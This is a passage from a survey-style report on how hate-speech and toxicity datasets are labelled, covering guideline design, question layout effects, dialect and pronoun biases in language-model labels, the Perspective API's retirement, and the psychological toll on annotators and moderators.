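| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition described hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Annotators who received it agreed with each other no more than those giving their personal opinion, and the posts that divided each group did not differ systematically. The annotators given the definition had apparently filled its gaps with their own views. A dataset with a one-sentence definition may therefore look prescriptive while its labels mostly record annotators' opinions.

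The researchers also asked the annotators with detailed guidelines to judge objectively and disregard their own feelings. They didn't ask this of the group with the short definition, so the request may explain part of the difference between the groups. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because setting feelings aside is little help to an annotator who has no rule for a difficult post.

A kappa of 0.78 is high for posts chosen because people had disagreed about them. Other projects with written rules have had lower agreement. Kappa was only 0.48 on the misogyny data of Guest and colleagues, though probably in part because misogynistic posts were rare.

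Röttger and colleagues also sorted 11 English datasets by approach, and judged that the Waseem and Hovy collection and the 2017 Davidson data fit neither approach. Waseem and Hovy gave annotators 11 criteria, but one required them to judge whether a tweet's hashtag was "problematic". The Davidson definition depended partly on what the writer of a tweet seemed to intend. Such instructions neither collect annotators' own opinions properly nor hold annotators to one standard. Both datasets show dialect bias, and part of it may come from instructions that left so much to individual judgement.

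### The order and layout of the questions

Labels can depend on how the questions appear on the screen, even when the definitions are identical. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five versions of the same task. All the workers read the same tutorial and labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In each version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets from the 2017 Davidson data.

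| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

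Annotators who labeled all their tweets for hate speech before labeling them for the other category gave 25% more hate labels than those who saw both categories on one screen. Two researchers who each used a different layout could therefore report quite different levels of hate in the same tweets.

Kern and colleagues suggest several explanations, which their experiment cannot separate. On a single screen, some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on without considering the other. Seeing the categories together may also have led annotators to think harder about the difference between hate and offence. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice may have been tired or bored the second time. In the two layouts that required this, each category received fewer labels when it came second.

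An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect of question order on hate speech labels. Annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share of tweets marked as offensive barely changed.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT models on the labels from each layout and tested them on the combined labels from all five. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on texts with the label and its accuracy on texts without it. Scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech and from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. The single-screen labels produced the weakest model for offensive language.

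These gaps are small, but models with similar accuracy can still make different decisions about individual tweets. Agreement between the predictions of pairs of models, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted much like kappa), ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech and from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language. Some of this disagreement could reflect differences between the annotators rather than the layouts, because no two groups used the same layout.

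Models did not score higher on test labels collected with the same layout as their training labels than on test labels from other layouts. This is some evidence that the models did not learn a distinct concept of hate from each layout. However, the same model's score could vary noticeably with the layout used to collect the test labels, so a published score partly depends on the test's design.

The experiment doesn't show which layout is best, because there is no independent count of how many tweets were hateful. Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts in the same project, so that no single design determines all the labels. They suspect that putting everything on one screen is the most common choice because it requires the fewest clicks.

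### Reminding annotators of their own experience

Dataset makers often record annotators' demographics, but recording them at recruitment doesn't ensure that annotators draw on what they know when they read a post. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tried to get annotators to recall relevant experience before they read a post.

Sixty participants read a short description of a local dispute, such as a town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants. A language model then asked them up to five questions about their own lives and turned the answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while labelling. Another 44 participants labelled the posts without these steps. Everyone rated 10 of 30 posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful". The researchers had written the posts to seem reasonable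 on the surface but potentially hostile to readers with relevant experience. One defends wanting a hometown to remain recognisable.

| Measure | Without the conversation | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "Clearly harmful" ratings | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| "Not harmful" ratings | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.111 | 0.066 |

In a sample of written explanations, participants who had been through the conversation based 50.8% of their judgements on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric. The figure was 20.8% in the comparison group, whose members relied much more on the literal wording. Remembering an experience did not always make people stricter. Some rated a phrase less harmful because they didn't recognise it from hostile discussions.

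The evidence is preliminary because only 104 people took part and the researchers do not report random assignment. They also designed the posts to divide readers, so the effect would probably be smaller on a random sample of posts. Agreement, measured by alpha, was close to chance in both groups. It fell from 0.103 to 0.001 for religion and from 0.130 to 0.031 for gender, but rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096, for immigration, which had more than half of the participants.

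Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just spent several minutes discussing prejudice could easily conclude that the researchers are looking for harm. Munir and colleagues reply that this pressure would have made the ratings more alike, but they became more varied. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison group's ratings leaned towards the harmless end of the scale. Making some of them stricter would spread the ratings more evenly even if everyone felt the same pressure.

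The posts about gender are harder to explain in this way. Their average rating fell only slightly, from 2.94 to 2.88, but the ratings varied much more, which suggests that participants moved in both directions. However, there were only six such posts.

The language model could also have influenced the labels when it rewrote people's memories as first-person accounts. The researchers checked 12 of these accounts and found that five contained at least one detail that the conversation did not support. They also warn that this kind of framing could be used deliberately to get particular labels. For instance, a company that wanted its product to look safe could remind annotators of the value of free speech before they started labeling.

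### Labelling facts or judging violations

Platforms usually want to know whether a post breaks a rule. They can ask annotators this directly, or they can ask only whether the post contains what the rule prohibits, such as a threat, and have software infer the violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that the second method produces harsher results.

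The researchers invented four sets of rules, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. The forum rules prohibited negative remarks about characteristics such as race or gender, threats, and obscene language. For each set, they collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people said whether each item had any of the three prohibited features, without knowing about the rules. Another 20 read the rules, said whether each item broke them, and then indicated which features justified their answer.

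In all four settings, items counted as violations more often when the researchers derived that judgment from the feature labels. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The labels from the two methods differed significantly for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals.

Part of this difference could come from how the labels are combined. If annotators wrongly see each of three features in 5% of harmless comments, and the mistakes are independent, software that treats any one feature as a violation will wrongly flag about 14% of those comments. But annotators who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. A remark that seems mildly obscene when annotators are only describing it may not seem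 obscene enough to justify a penalty.

The gap remained when the researchers told another group that they were assessing whether comments were respectful but did not give them the rule. The share of comments with significantly different labels rose to about 10%.

Classifiers trained on labels derived from features predicted people's direct judgements less accurately than those trained on the judgements themselves, and wrongly reported more violations. For forum comments, switching to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1.

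Balagopalan and colleagues call the feature labels "descriptive", but in a different sense from Röttger and colleagues' "descriptive annotation". They point out that an annotator who follows detailed guidelines to decide whether a post is hate speech is still classifying it, and may not be judging whether it breaks a platform's rules. A platform that removes posts automatically could therefore be too harsh even if its annotators apply the definition of hate speech perfectly.

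This concern also applies to checklists like that of Girón and colleagues. Their decision tree may correct some of the harshness, but only if it is trained on labels from people who judged violations directly.

### Why high agreement does not make labels fair

Detailed guidelines can make annotators agree, even when they are consistently applying an unfair rule. Agreement, which many dataset makers treat as a sign of quality, therefore doesn't show that the labels are fair.

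Suppose a rule classifies every post containing a certain racial slur as hateful, even when Black users are using the word in its reclaimed sense. Suppose also that the slur appears in 60 of 1,000 harmless posts in AAE and in 4 of 1,000 harmless posts in standard English. Annotators who all follow the rule exactly would agree on every post, so kappa would be 1, but they would wrongly label 6% of the AAE posts as hateful, compared with 0.4% of the others. A classifier that learned the rule perfectly would appear to make no mistakes, because the test labels would contain the same error.

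Dataset makers may also require high agreement in advance. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues required a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7 before annotators could start on the main sample. The guidelines annotators learn this way may not be neutral. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers' own perspective can still shape the categories when the task discourages annotators from using theirs.

Two groups of annotators might each be consistent and still reach very different conclusions. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), annotators relabelled 400 tweets from the Davidson data. They agreed with each other more when they had specific criteria, but their labels matched the original ones less often than chance would predict (a negative kappa).

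Agreement still matters for fairness. If two trained annotators often disagree, whether a post's author faces a penalty depends partly on who reviews it. Bias in a written rule is also much easier to find than bias from many annotators' unstated assumptions, because anyone can read the rule and challenge it. In the example above, a critic could point to the missing exception for reclaimed words.

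To test whether the rule behind a large prescriptive dataset is fair, dataset makers need evidence that doesn't come from applying the rule. They could run a small descriptive study that asks members of the affected groups for their own views on a sample of posts, then check whether the rule flags more of the posts that one group considers harmless than of those that another group does.

### Choosing an approach

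Prescriptive annotation suits a platform that has to enforce one policy. Users can reasonably expect the same rules to apply to everyone, and a classifier can't apply a policy consistently if its training labels reflect many different ones. The main difficulties are writing the guidelines and teaching them to annotators. A version of Facebook's moderator guidelines leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and even long guidelines leave some posts to individual judgement. Someone must also decide whose views to write into the rules, and may overlook marginalised groups. The findings of Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators for such a platform should judge directly whether a post breaks the rules, knowing what the label will be used for.

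Descriptive annotation is better for studying how people perceive abuse, or for estimating how many users would object to a moderation decision, but it needs many more labels for each post. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture requires dozens or hundreds of annotators per post. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 people rated 15 posts, producing about 9,600 sets of ratings, enough to label 3,200 posts three times each.

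When a task asks annotators for their own opinions, there is no correct answer, so careless mistakes are hard to tell from honest opinions, and a majority vote would discard the different views the task was meant to collect. There is a similar mismatch when a developer lets annotators decide for themselves what "harm" means but trains a single model on their answers, as Anthropic did with its preference data for dialogue agents.

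When annotators disagree, the right response depends on the cause. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes in their work on labelling the safety of AI output:

- Annotators misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's question instead of the model's reply. They need better training or checks.
- The policy is unclear, for instance about whether it prohibits quoting offensive language in order to teach. Its writers need to clarify it.
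- Annotators hold different values. Developers then have to decide how to take those values into account.

To look for the cause of disagreements without asking annotators to explain themselves, Oesterling and colleagues trained a simple model for each annotator that predicts their labels from 483 concepts, such as ammunition. Comparing these models shows which concepts lead different annotators to call a text unsafe. When the annotators were language models, the predictions were more than 80% accurate. But if two annotators treat swearing differently, their labels may not show whether they read the policy differently or disagree about swearing itself. The researchers accept that unclear policies and conflicting values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

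Dataset makers could make later corrections easier by recording the guideline behind each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied. Recording it takes extra work, and annotators may choose a label first and then look for a guideline to justify it. But with these records, a platform that later decided to allow reclaimed slurs could find the labels that depended on the old rule and have annotators review only those posts.

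## Labels produced by language models

When a platform changes its guidelines, it can relabel the whole dataset with a language model for much less than it would cost to pay people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid about 8.3 cents per label from crowd workers and about 0.1 cents per label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Many developers also need a replacement for Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, and Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. It offers no help with migration. In a support thread titled *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a representative of Discourse, which makes forum software, wrote that its customers were using a language-model feature that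 they could adapt to each community.

The closure affects researchers as well as platforms. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions and 29 to filter training text. Researchers had no control over the tool, which Jigsaw retrained without version numbers. When one team rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

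A language model behind a company's interface can change in the same way. For example, OpenAI's moderation service offers a "latest" model whose name stays the same when the model changes.

### How one model's labels reach many systems

Because smaller classifiers still check most posts, developers often use a large language model only to label the training data. They write a prompt that defines abuse, have the large model label thousands of texts, and train a small classifier to reproduce those labels, including any mistakes.

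Majority voting also corrects fewer mistakes when the labels come from a single model instead of several people. If three people each have a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless post, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. Asking the same model three times helps much less, because it usually produces the same label. In one repeat run, only 2.4% of the labels from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 changed. Companies that label their data with the same model could therefore end up with classifiers that wrongly flag the same kinds of post.

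Perspective had a similar influence. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers used its scores to train other classifiers, to remove text from the training data of language models, and to evaluate the finished models. If Perspective wrongly scored a harmless post in African American English (AAE) as toxic, a developer might remove the post from the training data. A model trained on the remaining text could then score low on toxicity partly because it rarely wrote in AAE. Hartmann and colleagues combined separate studies to give this account and did not measure how much bias carried over through all these steps.

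### Dialect bias in model labels

Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether dialect bias passes from a large language model to the classifiers trained on its labels. They had language models, including the now outdated GPT-4 and Llama 3, label seven hate speech datasets. They then trained classifiers on the labels for each dataset and tested the classifiers on tweets in African American English (AAE) and standard American English.

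The classifiers put AAE tweets in categories such as hate, abuse and racism more often, much as Davidson and colleagues had found with human labels. They also had a higher false positive rate on AAE tweets, and a difference in how much abuse the two groups post could not explain that by itself.

Okpala and Cheng also tried mentioning dialect in the prompt. Crowd workers in the 2019 experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues had called fewer AAE tweets offensive when they knew the dialect, but the language models labelled AAE tweets abusive more often when given the same kind of information. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that reduces bias in people will reduce it in a model.

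The problem persists in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 20 messages in both standard English and African American English (AAE), with the same content, and had each model label every version up to 50 times. On average, the models called the AAE versions toxic 9.1 percentage points more often and angry 15.3 points more often. Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and all 19 labeled them angry more often.

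Twenty constructed messages are a small sample, and AAE speakers might have written them differently. But the matched pairs make it unlikely that the gap comes from differences in content. Names had a much weaker effect in a separate experiment. Eighteen models rated people with typically Black names as only 1.2 points more aggressive on average, and the difference was statistically significant for just one model.

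Swearing may explain part of the dialect gap. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), GPT and BERT-based models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in African American English (AAE) as in general American English. Profanity correlated more strongly with the models' predictions than with labels from members of the AAE-speaking community.

Developers sometimes prompt a model to answer as a person of a particular race or gender, hoping to reproduce that group's views. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) found that models given such personas show biases that differ significantly from those of human annotators. A persona is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting members of the group.

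### How "you" became a sign of toxicity

Bias in model labels can also involve ordinary words unrelated to any group. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied 1.25 million comments from news sites that crowd workers had labelled. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question and definitions as the crowd workers, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human raters had.

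The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that most human labellers considered harmless. Second-person words include "you", "your" and "yourself". Detoxify is a small open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

| Labeller | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

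The pattern also held among comments of similar length, so it did not arise only because long comments have more room for both "you" and insults. The Claude models' strictness did not fully explain it either. Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, compared with 7.6% for the human majority, so Yue and Vance also limited seven language models to flagging about as many comments as people had. Each model still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none.

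Comments that address someone are also more likely to contain a question or a disagreement, and the models could be reacting to that instead. To test the effect of the word itself, Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" or "them" by a fixed rule and had Haiku label the original and edited comments together in random order. They also made the opposite change in comments that contained "they" but not "you". The next table includes only clearly harmless comments, meaning those that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic.

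| Comments and edit | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Replies at least two levels down, "you" to "they" | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| Comments that start a thread, "you" to "they" | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| Replies at least two levels down, "they" to "you" | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| Comments that start a thread, "they" to "you" | 17.0% | 22.1% |

Swapping pronouns by a fixed rule can produce awkward sentences, so the researchers also had Sonnet paraphrase the comments, keeping their tone and meaning. For deep replies, Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of the paraphrases in the third person. The difference was almost the same as with the fixed rule.

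Haiku may have detected rudeness that the human raters missed. One comment that no rater called toxic suggests that the reader ate lead paint as a child, which many people would consider an insult. No one rated the edited comments, and an insult may really be milder in the third person.

But rudeness that the raters missed probably explains only a small part of the pattern. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic in any way, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without second-person words and 42.9% of those with four or more. Raters who could see the comment being answered called fewer replies toxic than the original raters had.

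The bias can change what researchers conclude about online discussions. Second-person words appear in 23% of harmless comments that start a thread and 61% of those six or more levels down. Toxicity measured with Haiku's labels therefore rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas with human labels it falls by 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" in a 5% sample removed about two-thirds of the false rise.

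The researchers tried to correct the false rise by changing the prompt, but it grew when they told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and grew more when they let the model reason at length before answering. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to also made the result worse.

Haiku also flagged harmless comments containing "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages. The gap there was 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points when the prompt used each dataset's own definition of abuse, compared with 16.9 points on the news comments. In conversations between people and chatbots, a second-person word made almost no difference. All the data is in English, and Yue and Vance tested no commercial models other than Claude, so the size of the effect may differ for other languages and commercial models.

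### Why good agreement can hide such a bias

Developers usually check a model by comparing its labels with human labels on a random sample and calculating kappa. Kappa is calculated only from total counts, so it can't show which harmless comments the model flagged.

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic and 900 harmless, and that half of the harmless ones contain "you". Two models could make equally many mistakes and distribute them very differently:

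| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless comments without "you" flagged, of 450 | 45 | 9 |
| Harmless comments with "you" flagged, of 450 | 45 | 81 |
| Agreement with people | 89% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Model B wrongly flags harmless comments containing "you" nine times as often as harmless comments without it, but its kappa is the same as Model A's. Two models could also have the same kappa if one of them wrongly flagged harmless comments in African American English (AAE) more often than those in standard English.

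Yue and Vance proved a general version of this result for measures such as the change in toxicity with reply depth. On their data, a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as people did could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. A standard correction for the model's overall error rates assumes that mistakes are equally likely everywhere in a thread. It increased Haiku's false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points.

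Agreement with human labels still helps rule out poor labellers. Across all the language models and classifiers tested, higher kappa usually went with less distortion, and every language model agreed with the human majority less than a single human rater did. But agreement was a poor guide for choosing among the language models. When all seven flagged as many comments as people had, the two Claude models agreed best with the human labels but exaggerated the rise in toxicity most.

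### A possible effect on harassment datasets

Harassment labels could plausibly have the same bias, although Yue and Vance did not test a harassment dataset. Harassers often write directly to their targets, and so do people having an ordinary conversation. If a language model labels too many harmless replies as harassment, a smaller classifier trained on those labels could learn to treat the word "you" as evidence of harassment. It might then flag a woman who writes "I have asked you to stop contacting me".

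The same classifier could miss abuse that talks about its target in the third person, such as a rumour posted to a group. Changing "you" to "they" in comments that people considered toxic reduced the share Haiku flagged from 74.0% to 65.1%, which is some evidence for this. The effect on private messages is harder to predict because nearly everyone says "you" in them, as in the chatbot conversations where the bias mostly disappeared.

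### Human and model labels on TikTok

Despite these biases, training on model labels can produce a better classifier than spending the same money on human labels. Hakimi and colleagues studied hostility towards immigrants in German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. A language model first selected 25,974 comments about immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these for $416, while GPT-5.2 labelled all of them for $28, plus about $6 for the initial selection.

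The researchers trained four small language models on each set of labels and tested them on comments that at least three people had labelled. The table gives macro-F1, the average of a classifier's F1 on hostile comments and its F1 on the rest.

| Training labels | Labelling cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
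| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | Run on local computers | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.739 |

When trained on equal numbers of labels, three of the four small models did about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with human labels, and ModernGBERT did better with GPT-5.2's. Training on all of GPT-5.2's labels made german-bert worse but improved the other three models further.

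Only one person labelled each training comment. The majority label from three people would probably have been more reliable, but would have cost about three times as much. Hakimi and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to help choose which comments people labelled, including those in the test set. This could have affected the scores, although Qwen3.5, which played no part in the selection, also did roughly as well as people.

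Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had about the same balance of errors as those trained on human labels, with just over two false positives for every missed hostile comment. With Qwen3.5's labels, the ratio was about 3.2 to 1. Both models labelled far too many comments about border control as hostile, exceeding the human rate by 49 and 55 percentage points. This had almost no effect on the overall scores, but a platform using such labels could silence people who only criticise immigration policy.

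The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. With human labels, 2–14% of errors had a confidence above 90%, depending on the small model. The range was 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore catch fewer of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

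The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often GPT-5.2 labelled comments as hostile to immigrants. When it had to decide in one step, it flagged 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition. The share fell to 34%, within a percentage point of the human rate, when the researchers asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. They had originally split the question to help crowd workers, who rarely agreed when answering it in one step.

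### When to use model labels and how to check them

Model labels make most sense for large training sets, where paying people to label every text would be too expensive. A fixed model labels texts more consistently than a changing group of workers, and it spares people from reading thousands of abusive posts. To keep this consistency, developers need to record the exact model version, settings and prompt. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers, because a company can't withdraw a copy that researchers have saved.

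People still need to label some texts, which developers should choose to reveal likely biases. Törnberg warns that comparing model and human labels on a small sample is unlikely to uncover the effects he found. If 3% of a dataset is in AAE, a random sample of 500 posts would contain only about 15 AAE posts, too few to detect a nine-point gap reliably. Choosing 250 posts in each variety would test for the gap much better with the same number of labels. Developers could do the same for posts with and without "you", or for each topic.

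Yue and Vance developed a method called Threadsafe that uses human labels to correct a model's results. It predicts how likely each comment is to be toxic, then selects comments for people to label. Comments have a higher chance of selection if they strongly affect the quantity being measured or if their labels are hard to predict. In the simplest case, estimating the number of toxic comments, the calculation is

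estimated total = Σ *p*ᵢ + Σ (*z*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) / *π*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the predicted chance that comment *i* is toxic, *z*ᵢ is its human label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and *π*ᵢ is its chance of selection. The first sum covers all comments and the second only those that people labelled. If a comment has a predicted chance of 0.7 but people call it harmless, the error is −0.7. If its chance of selection was 1 in 50, the calculation counts that error 50 times, to stand in for similar comments that nobody labelled. On average, this removes the prediction error even if the model is badly biased.

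In simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to reject Haiku's estimate that toxicity rises by 0.93 points per level, but 250 were not. Even 8,000 were too few to tell whether the slight fall in the human labels was real. The method corrects measurements such as the overall rate of toxicity but not the model's labels on individual comments, so a classifier trained on those labels could still be biased.

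Threadsafe also treats the human labels as correct, so any dialect bias in them carries over into the corrected result.

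## Who is harmed by the material in the datasets

Labelling a dataset with a language model spares people from reading most of the abuse in it, but someone still has to read the texts used to check the model. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) names three groups that such text can hurt: people who work with the data, people who read research about it, and people represented in it. The people represented include both those a post attacks and those who wrote the posts, and their interests can differ. For example, a woman may want an abusive message about her removed, while its author may only want to stay anonymous.

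Kirk and colleagues also distinguish harmful text that researchers seek out from text they find by accident. A hate speech dataset has a higher proportion of harmful text, but its annotators know what to expect. Someone checking a general collection of web pages may come across a threat or a description of rape unprepared.

### Annotators

Kirk and colleagues advise research teams to explain the risks before work starts, hold regular check-ins, limit exposure, offer psychological support and discuss the project at the end. Limiting exposure is the hardest of these. They suggest active learning, which reduces the number of texts people have to label but raises the proportion that are abusive. At the rates in OpenAI's test, annotators looking for 1,000 undesired texts would read about 2,500 texts instead of 29,000, but they would still read 1,000 undesired ones, with far less harmless text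 in between. Their exposure to abuse falls only if the classifier then needs fewer undesired examples.

Image moderators can blur pictures or turn them grey, but text is harder to make less distressing because masking the worst words may hide what the annotator has to judge.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe the protections Anthropic used when 324 American crowd workers tried to provoke dialogue agents into harmful replies, a practice called red teaming. The workers produced 38,961 conversations, and a smaller group reviewed a random sample of 1,000. The researchers took advice from professionals who had managed such work at technology companies:

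- The instructions described the upsetting content that workers might see and encouraged them to take breaks.
- Workers attacking the models chose their own topics and could avoid any that distressed them.
- Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it.
- Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, because quotas add to the stress of the work.
- Reviewers shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff.

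Most of the people attacking the models were not paid by the hour. Of the 324, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations.

Ganguli and colleagues also asked reviewers to rate how strongly the tasks they had just finished made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). They received 49 responses from 15 people. The average rating was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive", the highest of the ten. Several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work.

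These averages are weak evidence about the effects of paid moderation at scale. A mean of 0.31 over 49 responses adds up to about 15 points, which could come from 15 reports of mild upset or from three responses at the top of the scale, one just below it and 45 zeros. Fifteen people are also too few to rule out a fairly common harm. Even if none of them had been harmed, a rate of up to 18% among similar workers would still be plausible.

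The reviewers were also an unusual group, because the researchers limited the task to workers with whom they had a closer relationship. They sent the survey by hand through the chat channel, so responses came in irregularly. Anyone who disliked the task could stop doing it or ignore the survey, which was optional. The survey asked about feelings straight after a task, so it would have missed sleep problems or intrusive memories that began weeks later.

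### Paid moderators

Commercial moderators sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift, many within 10 to 30 seconds, and they see images and videos as well as text. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company serving the entertainment industry. About 77% had seen hate speech at work and 34% child sexual abuse material.

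On a standard questionnaire, 24.4% of the moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third scored in a range associated with clinical depression. Those who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which can develop from exposure to others' suffering.

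An earlier anonymous online survey found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of moderators, but traumatised people may have been more likely to answer it. That bias is less of a concern at this company, where 80% responded. The link with daily exposure is weaker evidence of causation, because moderators reported how often they saw content that *they* found distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more of it distressing. Spence and DeMarco also had no comparison group of people in other jobs.

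The outsourcing company TaskUs reached a more reassuring conclusion after following 311 of its moderators, who received paid time for resilience training (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*). Secondary trauma did not rise significantly in their first 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

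TaskUs employed both the researchers and the moderators and screened applicants for psychological risk before hiring them, and the study had no untrained comparison group. Only 131 moderators completed the third survey. Their burnout on the second survey averaged 17.7 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with about 19.4, calculated from the published averages, for the 180 who did not complete the third. Some of those 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left because of the work, so the final results probably look somewhat better than they should.

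Some moderators have taken their employers to court. Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work, and a settlement by Meta with moderators who accused it of failing to protect them. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that moderators in Nairobi, Kenya, say the job caused them lasting psychological harm. Meta hired them through the contractor Sama, and the legal dispute is partly about whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for people it never formally employed. Researchers who buy labels through a crowd-work platform are similarly distant from their annotators. Kirk and colleagues accept that, as researchers at well-funded Western institutions, they cannot claim to have centred their advice on the views of underpaid annotators.

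### Researchers and readers

Researchers read abuse when they collect posts, clean data and examine a classifier's mistakes. Kirk and colleagues suggest writing and testing the software with dummy text, and using the real posts only once it works.

Researchers also risk harm when they publish their results. After a 2021 paper on annotating misogyny appeared, its authors faced online abuse, publication of their personal details, complaints to their funders and attacks by politicians. Opponents also sent information requests purely to waste their time. One of those authors, Leon Derczynski, helped write the guidance by Kirk and colleagues, which draws partly on this experience. The guidance recommends warning the university's press and legal departments before publication and removing private phone numbers and email addresses from the web.

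Examples in a paper can distress readers, and repeating a stereotype may spread it further. Kirk and colleagues recommend using few examples, replacing slurs and group names with placeholders, and putting a content warning at least a page before the first example. Too much masking prevents readers from judging whether a label is reasonable, because they need to know roughly what the post said.

### People attacked in the posts and people who wrote them

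People usually stop seeing an insulting post on a social network within days. A dataset keeps the post in a file that anyone can download and search for a name. Other researchers may copy the file, merge it into a larger collection or quote the post in a paper. The person the post attacks rarely knows about this and has no say in it.

People whose posts are collected in a dataset lose control of them. If someone regrets a post and deletes it, the platform removes its own copy but has no access to the files on researchers' computers. Kirk and colleagues point out that leaving names in a dataset takes away the post writers' right to be forgotten. Removing usernames helps only partly, because a reader can paste the exact words into a search engine and find the account while the post is still online.

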